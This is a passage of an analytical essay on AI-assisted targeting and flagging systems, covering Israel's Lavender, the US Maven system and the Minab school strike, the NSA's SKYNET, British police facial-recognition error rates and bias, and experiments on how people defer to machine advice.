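If the IDF's description is accurate, a Lavender entry is only a starting point for an analyst. She gathers her own evidence and could point to it if a superior asked why she had approved an attack on this man. If Abraham's sources are right, she could say only that the system had marked him and that he had a man's voice. In that case, somebody had already made the important decisions by approving the general use of the lists, accepting the error rate and setting the threshold. The Post's account falls in between. A reviewer with one human source could cite some evidence about the person, though less than the army had previously demanded, while a reviewer in a unit that "cut all the work" could cite none.

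The Post also reports that analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, so they had access to reasons of some kind. But an officer who approved dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each would hardly have had time to read them. The reasons also did not reach senior commanders, whose daily reports did not show whether an algorithm or a human source had produced a recommendation. "Everything was treated as the same," said a former senior official, who doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew the difference. The commanders with the most authority may therefore have been less able to judge a recommendation than the analysts below them.

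Something similar happened with the estimates of civilian harm. The soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its analysts used the number of phones connected to a nearby tower to estimate how many people remained in the district, then divided this by the usual population. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light, and a commander could decide whether to bomb it. A commander who saw only the green light would not have known that the formula ignored phones that were switched off and children who had none.

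### New testimony in 2026

The largest body of new testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham, who wrote the original article, and Rachel Szor. It premiered in Venice in September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the Guardian produced the film, which draws on testimony from 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services.

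The film *‘NAZA’* makes a graver accusation than the 2024 article. A reviewer who approves a wrong name after 20 seconds has carelessly missed a mistake he might have caught, but Abraham and Szor (2026) contend in the film that the killing of civilians was "calculated and intentional". A Guardian editorial, published in Italian as Internazionale's *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026), describes people who built a system that warned them women and children would die in large numbers, and who told themselves that others were responsible. Some were proud of their work. If this is accurate, showing these people more information would not have been enough, because they already had the information that mattered most and thought somebody else should act on it.

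The film's twenty-four witnesses are much stronger evidence than the earlier six, but the same journalist found both groups, and some people may be in both. The film also builds on earlier reporting by +972, Local Call and the Guardian. The Post's investigation therefore remains the more useful check. Israeli leaders have dismissed the film as an invented story, although the editorial says that almost none of its critics in Israel had seen it. Jutarnji list's *Procurila šokantna svjedočanstva izraelskih obavještajaca o tajnim sustavima za likvidacije* (2026) gives the official position that Israel made great efforts to avoid civilian casualties.

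In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (+972, 2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. This interpretation is hostile and assumes a good deal about motives. But the worry behind it holds whatever the motives were, because a file with a name, a rating and an officer's approval looks the same whether the officer spent five hours on it or 20 seconds.

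### What the American Maven system does

The main American system is Maven. As publicly described, it flags objects and places and does not rate every inhabitant of a territory the way Lavender reportedly does. It has two parts. One is computer vision software, which contractors trained on huge quantities of drone video and other images to pick out things such as vehicles and people in new footage. The other is a display that combines drone, radar and satellite feeds with written reports. Google left the project in 2018 after protests about its role, and Palantir replaced it. Palantir's display is called the Maven Smart System.

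*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes how people use the system. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and work out details such as fuel and munitions. Staff then plan the strike by clicking and dragging items on a screen. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system. A human still decides whether to attack.

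*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to cut targeting time by a factor of 100. With it, 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the war against Iran, senior commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. None of these figures measures how often the targets were wrong.

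### Maven in Somalia and Syria

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examines whether Maven made strikes safer for civilians. The Pentagon introduced Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. In Somalia it went to Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. Its models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

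Shabibi reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that the system reduced it. This is a reason to doubt any general claim that AI makes strikes more precise, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon still keeps secret which strikes used the algorithms, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without them. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and that alone could explain the increase.

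The study also describes a strike in which Maven's role is known. One night in 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer called Barakat was getting a lift home from two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was trained on the compound, and the human observers missed the friends' vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. The two friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

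This flag was correct as object detection because there was a vehicle, but it contained no information about whether the people inside were a threat. Somebody still had to judge that. The commander may have had other grounds for suspicion, but if so, the military has not made them public.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. American officials said the air campaign began at 9.45 that morning. A resident who had been in touch with four people with direct knowledge of the attack told Amnesty International (2026) that staff began calling parents to collect their children around 10. The provincial governor said the school was struck at 10.45.

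Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were in the building, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and that at least 165 people died, including teachers and parents. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. A Bloomberg investigation found more than 150 dead, 123 of them children, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026). Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles struck the site, which was next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate and guided, and had not gone astray. Someone therefore aimed at the building, either knowing it was a school or mistaking it for something else.

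The American government was slow to discuss its part. Reuters reported as early as 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. By June, Airwars notes, the United States had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week. The Pentagon had still not published them on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

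### How a school stayed on the target list

The best account of the error comes from people who described the inquiry to journalists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report on what investigators found. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry.

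The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. According to the *New York Times*, the imagery the military used for the Minab target was seven years old.

Better information was easy to find. Albergotti reports that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, and that Reuters found the school in an Iranian business directory. But a reviewer with only the old material had little reason to look. The Minab entry did give a reason for attacking the building, which was that it was a naval facility, and this had once been true. But the entry lacked corroboration from any more recent source, and reviewers could not provide it by repeatedly checking the same outdated record.

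Target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, might have caught the error, but American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that no commander could conceivably skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, reviewed its targets before the attack, but it is unclear whether it carried out the vetting.

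Albergotti's sources describe another check, in which reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare new and old satellite images in detail. Nobody has established whether they asked for this at Minab. The procedure is weak because the software, which is good at detecting changes, is used only after a human has noticed something.

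### The dispute over AI's role

In the days after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti rejected this in an article in March. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the compound had probably been on a list the military had built over decades, and that human analysts had failed to spot or record the school. They said that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, and that it could have processed the public evidence that people had missed.

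In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry had a different emphasis. Vedomosti summarises the findings as outdated intelligence, late updating of satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts, including at the office for protecting civilians. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, because reliance on AI was only one of several causes in Bloomberg's account. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

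These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Neither Bloomberg's officials nor Albergotti's sources blame image-recognition software for mistaking a school for a naval base. If Maven recommended the site, it most likely drew on the outdated entry and passed on a human error, faster and perhaps with more apparent authority. Staff could then have trusted the recommendation too much, as the officials say, and the mistake could still have begun where the sources say it did.

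Accounts conflict over what the software did during the campaign. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources describe language models as tools for summarising documents, far from making targeting decisions. Suggesting a target is different from deciding to attack it, but at that rate the time available to check each suggestion matters a great deal. No public account includes how much time the reviewers of the Minab target had.

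David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would explain little about how the error got through, because the human could have approved the strike based on the old entry.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a second-hand report. Some targeting experts had already proposed that software compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a human. Such a check could have found the school in Minab if it had searched sources outside the military's own database. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, puts more of the blame on the people in charge. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no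 excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he said, he could barely find people to do the work.

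## How often are the flags wrong?

The mistake at Minab became public because the building was full of children. A wrong name on a list of suspected militants attracts far less attention, so outsiders mostly depend on accuracy figures that agencies publish or their staff leak. For example, Ynetnews, relaying the Guardian's report, said Lavender had "a 90% accuracy rate". That phrase can mean two things, and under one of them most of the people flagged would not be militants.

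### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

The figure estimates precision, because intelligence staff got it by checking a sample of people already on Lavender's list for affiliation with Hamas. If it held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

But "90 per cent accurate" could also mean that a system correctly classifies 90 per cent of all the people it examines. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 of them were fighters and that the system was 90 per cent accurate for both fighters and everyone else. It would flag 27,000 fighters and miss 3,000. It would also wrongly flag 227,000 of the other 2,270,000 people. Only 27,000 of the 254,000 people flagged would be fighters, a precision of about 11 per cent.

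The general formula also needs the false positive rate, the share of non-targets that the system flags. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real targets that the system catches and *f* the false positive rate, then precision is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). In the example, *b* is about 1.3 per cent, *s* is 90 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent.

To reach 90 per cent precision with the same 27,000 correct flags, the system could make only 3,000 false positives among 2,270,000 people, a false positive rate of about 0.13 per cent. It would then classify about 99.7 per cent of the population correctly. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a system that never flagged anybody would classify about 98.7 per cent correctly.

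Lavender as Abraham's sources describe it can't fit the second reading, since 37,000 names are far fewer than 254,000. The first reading conflicts with the 30,000 fighters assumed above, because 90 per cent of 37,000 is 33,300. Even if the list included all 30,000 fighters, only 81 per cent of its names would be correct. Either there were more fighters than that, or the people who checked the sample counted some non-fighters as correct.

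Both are plausible. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that Israeli military intelligence later had a list of 47,653 people whom it considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Affiliation with Hamas is also a looser test than being a fighter. Abraham writes that Lavender was known to mark some people with only a loose connection to militant groups, and it is unclear whether the staff counted them as errors. If the staff checked only whether the named man belonged to Hamas, they would also have missed cases in which he had given his phone to somebody else.

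The size of the sample matters less than these doubts. If it contained 300 names, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 87 to 93 per cent, which means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly listed. That range assumes the staff judged everyone they checked correctly.

### SKYNET's search for couriers

A larger share of flags are wrong when the people sought are rarer. In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was testing SKYNET, a program meant to find al-Qaeda couriers from phone records. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's leaked slides. Analysts had the phone identifiers of seven known couriers and wanted to find people who behaved similarly among about 55 million identifiers seen in Pakistan.

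The analysts tested the method by hiding one courier at a time. They trained the model on the remaining couriers and on 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers, then tested whether it could identify the hidden one. Their first version compared each phone with the average courier. When set to catch half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the ordinary phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut this to 0.18 per cent. Adding phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" reduced the rate to 0.008 per cent, though the model still missed half the couriers.

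These rates are very low, but Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that 0.18 per cent of 55 million is about 99,000 false positives. The better version would still produce 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 100, again an assumption, the better version would catch 50, and about 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. With 1,000 couriers, about 10 per cent would be correct.

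The test probably made the model look more accurate than it was. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it trained the algorithm. Seven people are very few to train or test a model on. They also all worked for the same organisation, so finding the seventh from the other six shows little about how well the model would find couriers who travel or use their phones differently.

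The analysts also checked how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the NSA was already monitoring. There were 21, whereas a random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one. They took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and it does show that the scores were better than chance. But a monitored phone belongs to someone the agency suspects, who may not be a courier, and the slides give no outcome for the other 479.

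The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, whom the slide identifies as working for Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers militants may well travel much as their couriers do. The slide also lists a number for him in an American terrorism database, so the model's score matched an existing suspicion. Neither the score nor the suspicion proves that he carried messages for anyone.

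Privacy International's headline overstates this evidence. The slides describe their findings as preliminary and record no strike on anyone SKYNET flagged. A second set, also published by The Intercept, describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports and decides which deserve priority. In *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, SC Magazine doubts the claim about deaths, although an expert it quotes considered the training data unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. The public record doesn't show whether the agency refined the tool, dropped it or used it to choose people for attack.

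### Moving the threshold

The NSA could report such low false positive rates because it was willing to miss half the couriers. Everyone who sets a threshold makes a trade of this kind, and British police have published unusually clear figures for theirs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software police use to search the Police National Database for faces. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets, and mixed the pictures with about 180,000 custody photographs. They then removed the volunteer from the database for some searches, so any name that came back in those searches was wrong.

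| Threshold | Volunteer in the database: searches that missed them | Volunteer not in the database: searches that returned someone anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds about seven more of every hundred people who are in the database, but nearly three in a hundred searches for people who are not in it then name a stranger. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds less than one more person in a hundred, while a third of the searches for absent people name someone. With no threshold, every search for an absent person would name someone. A detective with time to rule out bad leads might accept a lower threshold than an officer who means to arrest whoever is named.

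The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person is in the database. This figure accounts for misses but not false positives. The Home Office would not tell journalists the threshold, but going by the table, a hit rate above 99 per cent implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

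False positives are probably more common in real use than in the test. The volunteers' pictures were generally good, and the national database holds some 19 million images, over a hundred times as many as the researchers used. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a later test of live cameras, uses the rule that ten times as many faces to compare against means about ten times as many false positives, as long as the rate stays low.

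Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to produce wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The chiefs ordered a threshold high enough to shrink these differences considerably, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent.

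That drop is far larger than we would expect from the table. In the laboratory, even the strictest setting loses only about 8 per cent of the correct matches, whereas the police lost three-quarters of all their matches. Most of the lost matches may have been wrong, or real security camera pictures may score much lower than the volunteers' photographs did, in which case the police lost many correct matches too. It could easily be some of both, and nobody has published a follow-up that would settle the question.

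### Errors by ethnic group and sex

False positive rates differed greatly between groups, which the averages do not show. At a threshold of 0.80, the researchers found false positives in 0.04 per cent of searches for absent volunteers who were white, 4.0 per cent for those who were Asian and 5.5 per cent for those who were Black. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women, 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for white women. It was 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those over 41. At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives in any group. The test included only 60 Black women, so their exact rate is uncertain, but the difference from Black men is too large to attribute to chance.

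The person at risk of a wrong match is someone in the database who resembles the face in the picture, usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group. The number of people wrongly matched in each group therefore also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the effect of searching for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29 per cent of the wrong top matches, compared with about 69 per cent of arrests, while Black women would make up 9 per cent of the wrong top matches, compared with about 1 per cent of arrests.

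Newer software is less biased, at least in tests. Cognitec, which makes the software, told Biometric Update that versions released since the one police use have much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia that showed no significant difference between groups at some settings in laboratory tests. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate still found that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). Auditors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which make reliable matches harder.

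In live face recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Each check is much less likely to produce a false positive, but the cameras scan many more people. The 2026 test covered one such system, Corsight's Apollo 4, at a threshold that some police deployments have used. It recognised volunteers on the watchlist in 89 per cent of their appearances. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the researchers expect one false alert for every 5,700 times someone not on the list walks past.

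About 35,000 people passed the cameras on one of the days the researchers filmed in Oxford Street, London. A crowd of that size would set off about six false alerts. With the same system error rate, about 60 per cent of all alerts would be correct if ten people in the crowd were on the watchlist, but only about one in eight would be correct if one person was.

Essex Police's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026) says accuracy "cannot be explained by a single figure" and recommends using two, the hit rate and the false alert rate. This is good advice, but an officer deciding whether to believe an alert also needs the base rate. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex had paused its live facial recognition cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

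The differences between groups in the Corsight test were not statistically significant at that threshold. But the researchers recorded only seven false alerts, involving three people, none of them white, and that is too few to show that the groups fare equally. At a lower threshold, where there were 48, Black volunteers set off false alerts on 3.5 per cent of their walks past the cameras and white volunteers on 0.12 per cent. (The watchlist in the test had 180,000 faces, so both figures would be much smaller in ordinary use.)

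### Maven and other military figures

Armed forces publish nothing comparable about systems that flag people. The most specific American numbers are for recognizing objects. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent.

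Bloomberg published those data in 2024, and the software may well have improved since. Recognising an object is only one step towards choosing a target, so the data also don't mean that 40 per cent of Maven's suggested targets were wrong.

An experimental US Air Force system did worse in 2021. It was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence, which would have misled a reviewer who saw only that score. Major General Daniel Simpson said, "It was confidently wrong," and blamed the training data.

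### Why real error rates stay unknown

Laboratories can measure errors because they know who every volunteer is, but police and soldiers usually don't know whether the people they flag are the right ones, and often nobody finds out. Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025 British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The government has since asked the inspectorate to examine whether the bias has affected anyone, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

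Wrong predictions are also hard to count because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If officers warn a man that he is likely to be shot and nobody shoots him, the flag may have been wrong or the warning may have worked. Missed cases are even harder to count, because agencies have little reason to investigate people whom the system did not flag.

When the flagged person is dead, the record may hide the error altogether. An intelligence source who accompanied Israeli forces in Gaza told +972 Magazine, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." The magazine describes a battalion in Rafah that killed about 100 people and recorded them as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. An official security source confirmed that the army's count relied on commanders' reports early in the war. These cases seem to involve ground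 troops more than flags, and an unarmed man can still belong to an armed group. But if officers record everyone killed in strikes on flagged people as a militant, the records will show no wrong flags, however many there were.

The army compiled its later database more carefully, attaching a specific piece of intelligence to each fighter whose death it considers certain. In May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when the total death toll stood at 53,000. The magazine and its partners, Local Call and the Guardian, concluded that at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. Their sources cautioned that the database leaves out fighters the army could not name, and other research suggests that the total toll is also too low. The army at first did not dispute the findings, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect without explaining why.

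Whatever the true share of civilians among the dead, it doesn't measure how accurate the flags were. The death toll includes people killed in ground fighting and in strikes unrelated to Lavender, as well as the families of men it had identified correctly. If every flag had been right and every strike had killed one fighter and five bystanders, 83 per cent of the dead would still have been civilians. A better test would compare the people Lavender marked with the 47,653 names in the database, which reportedly come from documents the army acquired from the armed groups. The army could do this, but no result is public.

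Arrests can distort the evidence in a similar way. Suppose that a group of 1,000 people on a police list and a group of 1,000 people off it each commit 100 offences in total. If officers watch the listed group more closely and solve 20 of its offences but only ten of the other group's, the arrest records will make the listed people look twice as criminal. A department that judged its list by arrests would conclude that the list worked, and a model trained on those records would give the same people higher scores next time. In Chicago, listed people were more likely than their matches to be arrested for shootings, so anyone evaluating the list by arrests alone could have mistaken the list's effect for proof of its accuracy.

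An agency can also change the error rate by changing the definition of a target. If a list of 1,000 people contains 800 fighters, 100 police officers employed by Hamas and 100 people with no connection to Hamas, it is 80 per cent correct when only fighters count as targets and 90 per cent correct when anyone affiliated with Hamas does. The broader definition lowers the error rate without improving the system or making the police officers any safer.

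Lowering the threshold also changes the error rate, because it adds people whom the system scored lower. If officers lowered Lavender's threshold after intelligence staff had checked their sample, the 90 per cent figure does not cover the people added by that change.

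## Do people check a flag or go along with it?

A high error rate matters less if the reviewer catches the mistakes. Psychologists were studying how people treat advice from machines, often in cockpits and hospitals, long before today's systems existed. They have found that people can trust a machine too much or too little.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine missed. An officer might arrest the wrong man because a face search returned his name, or leave a woman without protection because her risk score was low.

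Algorithm aversion means people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment, and this can be just as deadly. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

The share of flags that a reviewer accepts does not show whether she checks them or goes along with them. Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 flags, 900 of them correct, and each rejects 100. The first rejects exactly the 100 false positives. The second rejects flags at random, so she rejects about 90 correct ones and accepts about 90 false positives. Both accept 90 per cent of the flags, but only the first improves on the machine. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they know which flags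 were wrong, and outside a laboratory they need luck to find that out.

The kind of task seems to matter too. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where the answer already exists and somebody could find it. Most research on aversion, they say, concerns predictions of what people will do. A face match is a diagnosis in this sense and a risk score is a prediction, so results for one may not carry over to the other.

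### West Point cadets and the general public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They saw only the verdict, without reasons, and a line stating that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers had decided at random whether the verdict was right.

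The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in a 2022 survey. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, in all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted for age, sex and other differences) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

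The bottom two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture would have shown that the AI was wrong. By either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did.

The paper also gives lower rates for changing an answer, 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, and does not explain the discrepancy. The denominators probably differ. In the lower set, the public's rates of 12.1 per cent for AI advice and 11.1 per cent for human advice add up to the 23 per cent in the table, so each seems to be a share of all rounds with advice, whoever gave it. The cadets' two rates add up to 12.6 per cent, which is close to the table's 14 per cent but does not match it. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.

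The researchers report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice (algorithm aversion) than to accept bad advice. But these figures must include many people who already had the right answer and kept it. The cadets' percentage is out of 516 rounds, which is roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of them. Even if the cadets had only been guessing, correct advice would have contradicted them about 129 times, yet the paper counts 229 rejections. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about algorithm aversion, though it is still good evidence about people following wrong advice.

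The researchers suggest that military education made the cadets more discerning, though they say they cannot prove it. The difference might instead come from skill. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, and the gap remained. They did not adjust for nationality or for the three years between the surveys, during which AI tools became far more familiar. They argue that the dates matter little because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is reasonable for the identification itself, but less so for people's willingness to believe an AI.

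Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The researchers interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but that would be so only if the description were true, and in the experiment the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. An intelligence officer who is told that a system is 90 per cent accurate is in much the same position as the cadets, because she can't check the claim herself.

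### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 members of the public came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn. It covered about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and did so more often in the harder rounds. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

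The researchers also measured people's knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience using it. With AI advice, people with the least background changed their answers in 20 per cent of rounds. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer trust it more, and only a longer one would make her more careful. But the study compared people with different backgrounds rather than training anyone, and few respondents were at the expert end, with only 25 of some 9,000 answering both knowledge questions fully correctly.

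### Random advice about whom to kill

People deferred much more in an experiment with a more disturbing subject, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants played a drone operator and saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could reconsider before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children.

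The researchers ran the task with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but when it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65 to 41 per cent online. People who kept their first answer had been more confident in it than those who changed theirs, so doubt about their own memory was part of the reason people reversed. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

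The robot's appearance hardly mattered. The version closest to a flag on a reviewer's screen was a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box and did not react to the participant's choice. Participants still reversed their identifications in 65 per cent of the cases in which it disagreed with them, compared with 68 per cent for an expressive humanoid.

These rates are far higher than those in the aircraft experiments partly because of how they were calculated. Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the robot disagreed, whereas the 23 per cent for aircraft covers every round with advice. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so if nobody gave up an answer that the adviser had confirmed, 23 per cent of all rounds is about 46 per cent of the disagreements. The tasks may explain the remaining gap, since people could compare an aircraft with a guide but could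 not look again at a symbol that had vanished from the screen.

Moral questions don't necessarily make people warier of AI either. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 187 people, including scholars and clergy, to assess answers to dilemmas from a newspaper's ethics column. The participants rated answers from the language model GPT-4 about as useful as the columnist's, and in a direct choice 57 per cent preferred the AI's. The study measured how good the advice seemed, not whether people would act on it when somebody's life depended on the outcome.

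### Advice that fits a suspicion

Most of these experiments concern objects and images. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes one in which people had to pick out a terrorist from several figures labelled with letters. Nobody who worked alone chose figure C. Among those told that an AI had identified C as the terrorist, 35 per cent chose C, making it the most frequent choice. One of them explained that "artificial intelligence makes no mistakes". Still, about two-thirds of those told did not choose C, even though they had little other information.

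Professionals may be influenced less by the fact that advice comes from a machine than by whether it matches what they already think. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed advice that agreed with their professional intuition, and did not blindly follow advice that disagreed with it. Such officers could correct a faulty system where their intuition is sound, but their review does not help where they share the system's mistake or hold a prejudice that the system was meant to counteract.

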